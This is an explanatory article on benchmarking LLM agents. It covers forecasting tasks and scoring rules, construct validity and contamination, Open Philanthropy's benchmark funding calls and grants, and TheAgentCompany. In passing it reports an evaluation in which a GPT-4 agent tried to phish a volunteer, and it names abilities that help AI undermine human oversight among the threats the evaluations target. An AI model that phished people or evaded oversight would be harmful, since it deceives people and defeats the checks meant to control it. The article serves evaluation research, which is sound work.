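# Benchmarking LLM agents on consequential real-world tasks: forecasting as a test and the difficulty of validating it

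## What these benchmarks measure and how a forecast is scored

A benchmark is a fixed procedure for setting and scoring tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The first widely used benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly consisted of self-contained questions with known answers. Since 2023, funders and researchers have tried to build harder benchmarks meant to show whether an AI system can do work that matters, and forecasting real events is one of the tests they have chosen. The system receives a question about the future, such as whether a disease will reach a certain number of cases by the end of the year, and returns a probability. Once the outcome is known, the organisers score the probability against it. The meaning of the score depends on who wrote the question, what the system could look up, how the outcome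 was determined, and which scoring formula the organisers used.

### Chatbots and agents

An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. A chatbot does little more than pass a person's message to the model and show the reply. An LLM agent connects the model to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as searching the web or running code, and returns the results so the model can choose its next action. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, used essentially this definition in its 2023 call for proposals for agent benchmarks.

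For example, in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by 31 December. A chatbot without tools has to answer from its training text, which ends at an earlier date, so it may have the totals for past years but not the current count.

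An agent can fetch that count. The model first writes a search query, and the program runs the query and returns the results. The model picks one, say the CDC's own page, and the program retrieves the page and hands back its contents. With the number of cases so far in hand, the model may ask for the pace of recent weeks, or for news of fresh outbreaks. When it stops searching, it weighs the material and gives a probability, perhaps 0.8. (Many chat products now search the web too, so "chatbot" here means a way of running a model more than a kind of product.)

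In Bosse and colleagues' system, an agent gathered evidence with a Google search tool and a tool for querying web documents, and one more model call turned that evidence into a probability. Bosse and colleagues distinguish research difficulty, the difficulty of getting better information, from judgment difficulty, the difficulty of predicting well from the same information. An agent can fail at research or judgment, and we can't tell which from the final number.

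### What a score stands for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one.

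Some tasks are synthetic, such as playing a text adventure or answering questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. These are easy to control, but it is hard to say what follows from a good result. Open Philanthropy observed that there is no obvious mapping from skill at chess to impact on the world, and expected sceptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions from the same score.

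Other tasks come from real jobs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a programming benchmark of 500 problems. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified began as an issue that developers of an open-source project had reported and then fixed. The model gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden automated tests then check whether the change works. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks of this sort, while about 41% used constructed tasks at least in part. Their sample stops at 2024, so it misses the newer benchmarks built from professional work.

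Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability or effect it is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, and Open Philanthropy illustrated it with an interview in which a researcher measures well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. An unhappy person may claim to be satisfied because that is the respectable answer, so the researcher records high well-being where it is low. The same concern applies to GSM8K. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its results as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

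Taking tasks from real work helps with construct validity but does not guarantee it, because the scoring can still be wrong. Ground truth is the answer a response is scored against, and programming benchmarks use hidden tests for this purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. One task description called for a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

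A benchmark is contaminated when the model being tested was trained on its questions or answers, or can look them up. When OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and a fragment of its description, the model reproduced the developers' original fix from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Because memorised solutions raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, a benchmark with both problems can still have an unremarkable average score.

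### The parts of a forecasting question

A forecasting question has no ground truth when someone asks it, so its author has to write down in advance how the answer will be determined. Resolution means declaring the outcome under those criteria.

The measles question has the usual parts. Its wording specifies the event, at least 2,000 CDC-reported cases for 2025. The deadline is 31 December 2025 in a stated time zone, and the source is the CDC's count. The resolution criteria for a question like this need to settle details such as whether probable cases count along with confirmed ones, and which figure applies if the CDC revises its count. Under the *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, question writers should also consider a fallback in case the named source stops publishing.

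The forecast date is the cutoff for the information a forecaster may use. Bosse and colleagues collected their evidence between 21 and 27 October 2025, about ten weeks before the deadline. Forecasting on 30 December would have been far easier, since almost all of the year's cases would already have been counted.

Metaculus recommends asking whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if a question's criteria had been met, a check it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because states now seldom declare war. In their instructions to the question-writing agent, Bosse and colleagues suggest asking instead about something countable, such as whether either side fires more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. That question is much easier to settle, though a war could begin without meeting the threshold.

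Precise criteria can also resolve a question in a way that contradicts what happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the question resolved "no". Anyone who had correctly expected the launch received a bad score.

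### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, which introduced a regularly updated forecasting benchmark, write it as

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Benchmarks average it over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, which makes 0.25 a handy mark for knowing nothing.

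The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.8 earns log 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and log 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Here the score closer to zero is better. (Some authors drop the minus sign and treat the result as a penalty.)

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
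|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier score and the log score differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 0.99 instead of 0.9 adds 0.17 to the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, but doubles the log penalty. A wrong forecast of exactly 1 receives an infinite log penalty.

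Both rules reward honesty. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the forecaster knows it. Reporting 0.7 gives an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 looks better whenever the event happens, but the 0.81 on the other occasions brings the average to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Retreating to 0.5 costs 0.25 as well. For any true probability p and report f, the expected score works out as

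p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the event, which no forecast can reduce. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than p, and it is zero only when f equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper. In the same example, reporting 0.7 averages −0.61 and reporting 0.9 averages −0.76.

Plain accuracy, which counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 0.5, lacks this property. Forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 for the event above would all be right 70% of the time. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, accept accuracy as a sanity check but not as a main measure for yes-or-no questions.

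A forecaster who reports the true probability scores best only on average. If the true probability is 0.7 and a rival says 0.6, the rival scores better whenever the event fails to happen (0.36 against 0.49), which is three times in ten. One outcome therefore cannot validate a probability. Bosse and colleagues note that each question has only one outcome, and that telling a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one takes many questions.

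Scores also depend on the base rate, or how often events of a given kind happen. Of the 1,494 questions that Bosse and colleagues' system resolved as yes or no, 436 (29%) resolved yes. A forecaster who always reports the base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), as Paleka and colleagues note, so answering 0.29 to every question would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, did clearly better, scoring 0.134. But on a set of rare events with a base rate of 5%, the same strategy of always reporting the base rate would score 0.0475, with no skill beyond knowing that rate. Comparing Brier scores from different question sets can therefore be very misleading.

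Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, an evaluator can gather all the forecasts near 0.7, for example, and see whether about 70% of those events occurred. Good calibration is useful, but a forecaster can have it while knowing very little. The forecaster who answers 0.29 to every question is almost perfectly calibrated on the set above, but gives no information about which events are more likely than others.

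### Superforecasters and market prices

Benchmark builders usually want to compare AI scores with a human score, and they often use superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from Tetlock's research on these tournaments, and his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, *Superforecasting*, made it widely known. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for the first human comparison on ForecastBench. Superforecasters earned their records on geopolitical questions, so they are not necessarily experts on measles or interest rates.

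The other common yardstick is the market price. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. When a contract trades at 62 cents, people who think the chance is well above 62% expect to profit by buying, and those who think it is well below expect to profit by selling. Their trades push the price towards a balance between these views, and observers read 62 cents as a probability of about 62%. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money until the contract resolves can move the price away from what traders believe. Metaculus has no trading and publishes an aggregate of its users' forecasts. Karger and colleagues group both kinds of platform as market sources, so the "market" figure in a forecasting benchmark may come from people who staked money or from people who only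 stated a probability.

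## What funders asked for and what they paid for

Several benchmarks in this field, including ForecastBench, exist partly because Open Philanthropy offered money for them. On 10 November 2023 it opened two requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public calls explaining what a funder will pay for and how it will judge applications. Ajeya Cotra (2023) announced both in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. One was for benchmarks of LLM agents, and the other for various kinds of research into the effects of LLM systems.

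### Why existing benchmarks could not settle the argument

In 2023, some experts expected LLM agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others expected a modest effect on a few sectors before the technology ran into fundamental limits. Open Philanthropy wanted tests from which people could extrapolate whether and when agents would be able to replace workers in professions that make up a large share of the labour market, cause large-scale destruction (such as stealing billions of dollars or killing thousands of people), or greatly accelerate research, above all on AI itself.

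Few benchmarks of the time tested agents. Some of those used games, and most of the others used small errands. WebArena, for instance, had tasks like finding the café closest to a university library or cancelling an order. Perfect performance on these tasks would not show how close an agent was to doing an accountant's job.

Open Philanthropy also had evidence from human forecasters. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and forecasters debated the chance of near-term catastrophes. Experts who worried about AI and experts who did not gave the same forecasts for scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MATH, a set of competition problems, but they still disagreed about the risk. If both camps expect a model to reach 80% on MATH by a certain year, neither has any reason to change its mind when a model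 does so. To settle the argument, a benchmark would need results that the two camps predict differently, or that both accept in advance as a reason to change their views. Open Philanthropy cited a follow-up project with sceptical and concerned experts as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests can change minds.

### The three criteria

Open Philanthropy's main requirements were the "three Cs": construct validity, consequential tasks and a continuous scale.

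For construct validity, a benchmark had to measure how much impact agents would have on the world in the near future. Applicants therefore had a much better chance if their tasks came up in a real profession, or in the course of real harm such as identity theft. They could simulate parts of the environment for safety or cost, but had to keep it as realistic as possible. A high score should make a sceptic more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions, and a low score should make a worried expert less worried for the time being. The second requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because a low score is only reassuring if the agent was a good one, and a model with clumsy tools can fail at tasks it would manage with better ones.

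A task is consequential if an AI's ability to complete it would imply a large economic effect or a large risk. Open Philanthropy's extreme example was a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. Its working threshold was lower. At least one task should take a typical expert in a fairly common and well-paid profession a few hours or more, and most of the others could be shorter. Hours of expert time are a convenient proxy for consequence, but a task can take hours without being consequential. Transcribing a long recording takes a person hours, for example, and software that does it has not transformed the economy.

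Open Philanthropy admitted that it was unsure how to achieve a continuous scale. Scores on several LLM benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50%, giving little warning that the models were close to succeeding. Such a jump can happen when a task has several steps that must all succeed. Suppose there are five steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the probability per step rises to 0.9, the probability of completion rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A grader who gave credit for each step would have recorded a rise from 60% to 90%, and would have noticed much earlier that the agent was getting close.

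Open Philanthropy therefore listed partial credit as its first remedy. The evaluation group METR had sorted attempts at its tasks into complete, partially complete and incomplete, but its agents took hundreds of actions on the harder tasks, enough for a much finer scale. In one of these tasks, an agent built on GPT-4 had to phish a volunteer. It researched the target and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it made was unconvincing. Experts could rate how close such an attempt came to success on a scale from 0 to 100, or evaluators could count how often a person had to step in. Benchmark builders could also provide a series of increasingly difficult tasks, from changing one feature in a small codebase to reorganising a large one, or choose tasks with a natural quantity to improve, such as the performance of a small machine-learning model.

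In return, applicants could give up several things that benchmark builders normally want. A single task could take hours and cost thousands of dollars to run. Human graders could use their judgment where no fixed rule would work. The slides for the webinar on the calls, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, give the example of call-centre work, where whether LLMs have surpassed people depends on what customers prefer. Two runs of the same agent could produce different results. Ten or twenty tasks would be enough, compared with 812 in WebArena.

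The last of these concessions, accepting a small number of tasks, makes scores much less precise. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 16 percentage points on ten tasks and less than 2 on 812. A benchmark of ten superb tasks can distinguish a hopeless agent from an excellent one, but it can't reliably rank two similar ones. Forecasting questions are easy to score and to produce in bulk, so a forecasting benchmark keeps much of the precision that Open Philanthropy was willing to lose.

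### Who could apply

Anyone could apply, including independent researchers, and Open Philanthropy would also make restricted grants to projects inside companies. Each project had to produce a suite of tasks and results from at least one baseline agent. In each task, an agent would pursue an objective by interacting with an external environment, such as a virtual computer or the internet, which could include people. One hypothetical task was to provide a good meal for four, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and with two hours to prepare. The agent would have to order the ingredients and hire someone to cook.

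Open Philanthropy ruled out benchmarks of chatbots without tools. It also excluded tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests or has good values, because it wanted to know how competent agents are when they do not refuse. Projects that mainly aimed to build a better agent were ineligible, though a project could improve an agent somewhat if its baselines required it. A task that a model could attempt without tools was allowed as long as the project tested agents on it. This rule matters for forecasting because any chatbot can answer a forecasting question with a number.

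METR, whose tasks Open Philanthropy cited as a model, could not apply because Cotra was running the call. Her husband, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, each lasting six months to two years and covering the cost of running models. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants. Public grant pages, such as Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, account for about $20 million of that. (Good Ventures is the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money.)

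| Recipient | Amount (US$) | What the benchmark should test | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 2,946,250 | Biology research and development | Good Ventures |
| Stanford University (Percy Liang) | 2,937,000 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
| New York University | 2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | 1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Open Philanthropy |
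| Center for Open Science | 1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and conducting research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | 1,052,500 | Accelerating AI research | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | 1,045,620 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | 863,143 | AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | 800,000 | Hacking | Good Ventures |
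| Boston University | 756,396 | Academic machine-learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley (Koushik Sen) | 739,866 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| FutureSearch | 606,600 | Forecasting geopolitical events | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | 547,452 | Web-based work of engineers, managers and accountants | Open Philanthropy |
| Metaculus | 532,400 | Forecasting, LLMs against people | Open Philanthropy |
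| Cambridge in America | 517,693 | Data science | Good Ventures |
| Harmony Intelligence | 469,625 (later 54,270) | Making money autonomously | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli | 400,000 | Cyberoffense | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | 397,350 | Accelerating AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| ETH Zürich (Florian Tramèr) | 130,000 | Attacks that overcome published defences | Open Philanthropy |
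| Forecasting Research Institute | 100,000 | Forecasting | Open Philanthropy |

The five grants for hacking and cybersecurity total $7.9 million, nearly two-fifths of the money in the table. The three forecasting grants total $1.24 million, or about 6%. Liang, Tramèr and ForecastBench's lead author, Ezra Karger, had commented on a draft of the call. Some of the people who shaped the criteria therefore went on to build benchmarks under them, which is hard to avoid in a field this small.

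Harmony Intelligence planned to build a public benchmark of how well agents make money on their own, the project closest to Suleyman's million-dollar test. Open Philanthropy first listed the grant at $469,625, but Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* now lists it at $54,270, after a revision in June 2025. By contrast, Good Ventures' *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks* records a further $265,000 for Kang's benchmarks under the same call in April 2025, nine months after the call closed to new applicants.

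### What the grants produced

Researchers usually thank a funder without naming the grant, so matching papers to grants takes some inference. The Carnegie Mellon grant is easy to match because *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office work developed at the university, acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy and has a subtitle nearly identical to the title of the call for proposals.

Narasimhan's grant at Princeton may have helped fund either or both of two papers. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) extends SWE-bench to problems that involve images, using 619 from 17 JavaScript projects. It credits Open Philanthropy, the software company Oracle and the US National Science Foundation. *CodeClash* (2025), another software-engineering benchmark, credits Open Philanthropy, the Laude Institute and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

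Zhang, Boneh and Liang (2024) built *Cybench* at Stanford from hacking-competition exercises in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. They too thank Open Philanthropy. The grant is dated July 2024 and the paper appeared in August, so most of the work must have been done before the formal award. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) credits Open Philanthropy and Cotra for feedback, and its subject fits the grants to Kenney and the Algorithmic Research Group.

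The forecasting grants are harder to match to specific products. The Forecasting Research Institute received $100,000 to collaborate with the laboratory of Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher. Three of ForecastBench's authors had earlier written a paper on LLM forecasting with Steinhardt, so ForecastBench is very probably the result. But Karger and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for a grant that lets them maintain the benchmark until at least mid-2027. That seems a lot to expect from $100,000, so there may have been a second grant. Metaculus has run quarterly tournaments between AI systems and people since 2024, as its grant required. FutureSearch had promised a free public benchmark on geopolitical events. In June 2025 it released Bench to the Future, a set of questions about past events, and Bosse and colleagues credit Coefficient Giving for their later work on generating questions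 automatically.

Governments soon used some of the benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's 2025 document *Capability evaluations are not on track* reports that the UK and US government institutes for AI safety ran Cybench and LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's biology benchmark, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models were released. This is good evidence that the money paid for something useful, but weaker evidence that the benchmarks served their original purpose of bringing experts closer to agreement. The same document begins by noting that experts still disagree significantly about what LLMs will be able to do.

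### The companion call on forecasting AI's effects

The second call of November 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on real-world impacts, also involved forecasting, but with people predicting what AI will do instead of AI making the predictions. It invited studies as well as forecasts, and suggested several kinds of project that the benchmark call had excluded: randomised trials of whether LLM products make workers more productive, polls on who uses them and for what, interviews with companies that deploy agents, and surveys or tournaments in which experts forecast AI's capabilities and risks.

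Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts of what would happen in the world if AI reached a given score on a certain benchmark. Such forecasts would give the score a real-world meaning that it lacks on its own. For example, experts might predict that an agent scoring 80% on a test of accounting work would displace a certain share of accountants. They could be wrong, but they would have committed in advance to an interpretation of the score.

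This programme stayed small. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy replaced the full application with an expression of interest of at most 300 words, and in May it paused the call to focus on other priorities. By then the programme had awarded $2 million in grants, including funding for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic impacts.

Open Philanthropy also gave the company Mantic $610,000, through a separate forecasting programme, to improve the forecasting ability of LLMs and apply it to AI governance. The benchmark call would have excluded such a project because its main aim is to raise performance.

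### Does better measurement speed up AI?

A good benchmark shows developers where their agents fail and gives them a score to improve. It may also attract investors by revealing commercial uses. Cotra expected the calls to bring superhuman AI somewhat closer, but thought the benefits outweighed this. If powerful AI was near, better measurements would help convince people of it and make it possible to tie precautions to specific capabilities.

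In September 2023, before launching the calls, Cotra surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years to check whether they agreed with the plan. Cotra was concerned about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people could each take a step alone. The most optimistic of them is likely to take it, even if most of the others rightly think it harmful. Thirty people replied. Asked whether the plan would be positive or negative, leaving aside other uses of the time and money, 11 answered "positive", 14 "lean positive" and one "lean negative". Four had no idea, and nobody answered "negative". Respondents' first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

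Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favour. The choice of respondents matters more than the non-response, because Cotra picked them all from a single community, though she tried to include its different schools of thought. The survey was designed to find out whether most of this community would want to stop the calls, and it did. It could not show how much benchmarks speed up AI, and the respondents had no data on that either.

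Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of the four who had no idea. Soares thought there was a good chance that evaluations would fail to measure the real issues and give a false sense of security. Even if they did measure the real issues, Soares saw no workable plan for what to do if they found dangerous capabilities, and would have preferred efforts to limit capabilities directly. This objection has little to do with acceleration, and it applies even to a perfectly accurate benchmark if nobody acts on the results.

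Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive. Habryka thought that smaller experiments costing less than $1 million were probably good on balance, but a $5 million training run on a large variety of game environments seemed bad.

When the grants became public, defun (2024) raised the same worry on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, objecting that at least two had gone to professors who develop agents. Narasimhan, at Princeton, described building autonomous systems as a research goal. Neubig, at Carnegie Mellon, had co-founded All Hands AI, the company behind OpenDevin, an open-source agent for writing software.

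One commenter replied that a funder can reasonably pay for the useful part of someone's work, particularly if it is a benchmark, because it is unusually easy to check whether the recipient delivered. The same commenter thought benchmarks could do harm by giving developers something to aim at, and was also mildly sceptical of the grants because projects of this kind are often underwhelming. The amounts looked normal for academic grants, though high compared with the salaries of the people needed. Another commenter thought $1.5 million would be well spent if it drew ten more academics into AI safety within a year, but probably not if it drew one.

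At the webinar for the calls, Open Philanthropy's Max Nadeau said that benchmark builders would put some effort into a capable agent, to show what existing models can do, but that most of the work should go into measurement. *SWE-bench Multimodal* is a fair test of how this worked in practice. The researchers gave their agent new tools for viewing web pages and spent 15 hours writing a JavaScript parser so that a rival system could take part. The new tools changed the solve rate by less than one percentage point with either of the two models, which suggests that the direct contribution to better agents was slight. The indirect contribution is harder to bound. The researchers hope the benchmark will encourage others to develop more general programming systems, which is the effect the critics had in mind.

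One partial remedy in the webinar slides was to keep some benchmarks unpublished. This works best for tests of dangerous abilities, where a few evaluators need the results and developers do not need the tasks. It is much less attractive for a benchmark meant to persuade sceptics, who will want to see what the agents did.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened a new call for proposals on capability evaluations in early 2025, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million and a deadline of 1 April. The purpose had shifted since 2023. Governments and AI companies had begun to discuss "if-then commitments", under which a company takes a specified step, such as pausing training, if its model reaches a certain capability. These commitments need reliable tests, and Open Philanthropy worried that the existing tests were not good enough.

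The call covered three areas. The first was new benchmarks for agents, now limited to capabilities relevant to global catastrophic risks. The second was the science of evaluation, including questions such as how much a model's results improve with better prompts and tools, and whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones. The third was access for independent evaluators, who need to examine models that companies have growing security reasons to restrict access to.

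Tests had also been quickly losing their usefulness as models improved. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first appeared, models scored below 2%. By the time the call opened, OpenAI's o3 had reached 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, o3 scored 87.7%, against 69.7% for experts with PhDs. Newer models have since beaten both of o3's scores.

Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Forum announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, drew an objection close to Soares's. A commenter called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and argued that nothing relevant to a decision follows from benchmarks like Cybench. The reply was that companies were not the main audience and that voluntary frameworks should not govern these decisions in the long run. It included the concession that current benchmarks are imperfect proxies and would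 have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

Dawn Song's group at Berkeley received a grant under this call of $3.39 million over three years for a benchmark covering every stage of a cyberattack, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. The grant is larger than any in the table above.

Other funders have supported related work. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body, had requested evaluations and agent designs aimed at extreme risks, and METR had offered bounties for tasks, but both programmes had closed by the time of the 2025 call. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, through its AI2050 programme. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on automating research and forecasting invites projects that build automated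 forecasting systems, so it is closer to the Mantic grant than to benchmark funding.

In the summer of 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency ran a joint funding call on the safety of systems with many agents. Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists grants of up to $300,000 and grants of $300,000 to $1 million.

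### What a proposal had to show

An applicant for a benchmark grant in 2025 had to start from a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving was most interested in AI research, mastery of unfamiliar adversarial environments, abilities that help a system undermine human oversight, and cyberattacks. It would consider other capabilities if the applicant could show that a catastrophe depended on them. In 2023, a benchmark of accountants' work could qualify because accounting is a large profession, but by 2025 that argument would not have been enough. Forecasting was not a listed priority either, so a proposal for a forecasting benchmark would have needed to name a relevant threat. The call mentioned LLM forecasting elsewhere, as an example of a capability that researchers might track in ordinary use.

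The next argument was for construct validity. The tasks should be bottlenecks in the threat model, or at least necessary and difficult steps, and they should resemble what professionals do, with the same tools where possible. An agent should have to work out the subtasks and chain them together unaided to earn a high score. This limits the use of partial credit. Testing the steps separately helps distinguish weak agents from one another, but an agent that can do every step on request may still be unable to plan the whole task.

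The required difficulty had gone up from tasks that take a typical expert a few hours to tasks that take world-class experts days or more, because Coefficient Giving wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger. When a test is easier than the real threat, failing it suggests that the danger is absent, but passing it proves little. Cybench, for example, measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and does not directly test whether an agent can discover the most valuable unknown vulnerabilities. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity call likewise seeks evaluations credible enough to "unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". A continuous scale, one of the three Cs in 2023, was now desirable but no longer required.

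Proposals also had to follow good scientific practice. Builders should keep a representative set of tasks private and measure whether models do better on the public ones, which would suggest contamination. They should document the model, the prompts and the scaffold (the tools and program built around the model). Comparisons with people were a bonus where relevant. Often these were meant to include both professionals and novices, with adequate tools, time, training and incentives.

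Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on the expression of interest, and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours, provided the applicant had already worked out what to build.

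## Benchmarks built from professional work

The most direct way to meet the funders' criteria is to give agents professional work and measure how much of it they can do. Benchmark builders have simulated a workplace, paid experts to write tasks from their own jobs, and bought projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The designs differ mainly in how tasks enter the benchmark and who decides whether the agent succeeded. Errors can occur at either step.

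### A simulated company

*TheAgentCompany*, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work, places the agent in an invented software company with websites for storing code, sharing documents, tracking projects and chatting. Evaluators run these websites on their own machines and can reset them to the same starting state for every agent. The other employees are language models, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The agent can message them for information missing from its instructions.

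The researchers chose the setting using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They looked for occupations with many workers and high salaries, and excluded those that require a lot of physical labour, such as nursing. They settled on a software company because it also needs managers, financial staff and a personnel department. They chose the individual tasks less systematically, using O\*NET's lists, their own experience and brainstorming with language models. Twenty students, engineers and project managers then spent about 3,000 hours building 175 tasks, or roughly 17 hours per task.

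Each task has checkpoints worth different numbers of points. Most of the checks are short programs that inspect the environment, for example to see whether a file exists or a message reached the right person. In 51 of the tasks, a language model grades some of the output as well. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

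One task is to manage the end of a sprint, a short period of planned work, for a database project called RisingWave. The agent has to move unfinished issues to the next sprint, notify the people responsible for them, run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover, upload a summary report, and revise the report after feedback from the project manager. In the run the researchers describe, the agent moved the issues (2 of 2 points) and sent the messages (1 of 1). It downloaded the code but failed to run the script (1 of 2), and never produced the report (0 of 2) or dealt with the feedback (0 of 1). It earned 4 of 8 points, and because it didn't finish the task, its score was halved to 0.5 × 4/8 = 25%.

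Grading could have gone wrong at several points. A program that checks for a message to a certain colleague might accept one sent to somebody else. An agent caused this kind of confusion in another task, when it couldn't find the person it needed and gave that person's name to a different user. If the agent had written its report, a language model would have judged whether the report was clear, complete and responsive to feedback. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have given that feedback while playing the project manager, and a competent agent could have lost points because of confusing feedback. The researchers examined all 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found one run with a problem of this sort, which they fixed.

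The point values also reflect someone's judgment. Downloading the code, a trivial step, earned as much as notifying the colleagues. An agent with 7 of the 8 points would have scored only 44%, because half of the credit is reserved for finishing the task.

The December 2024 version of the paper reported that the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. A later revision reports 30.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 39.3% with partial credit. That model dates from early 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. No human professionals attempted the tasks, so we don't know what a good employee would score. Agents did better at software engineering than at administrative and financial work that most people would find easier. Some got stuck because they could not close a welcome message. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) later reused the environment to test agents with a much larger set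 of tools.

### Deliverables that experts compare

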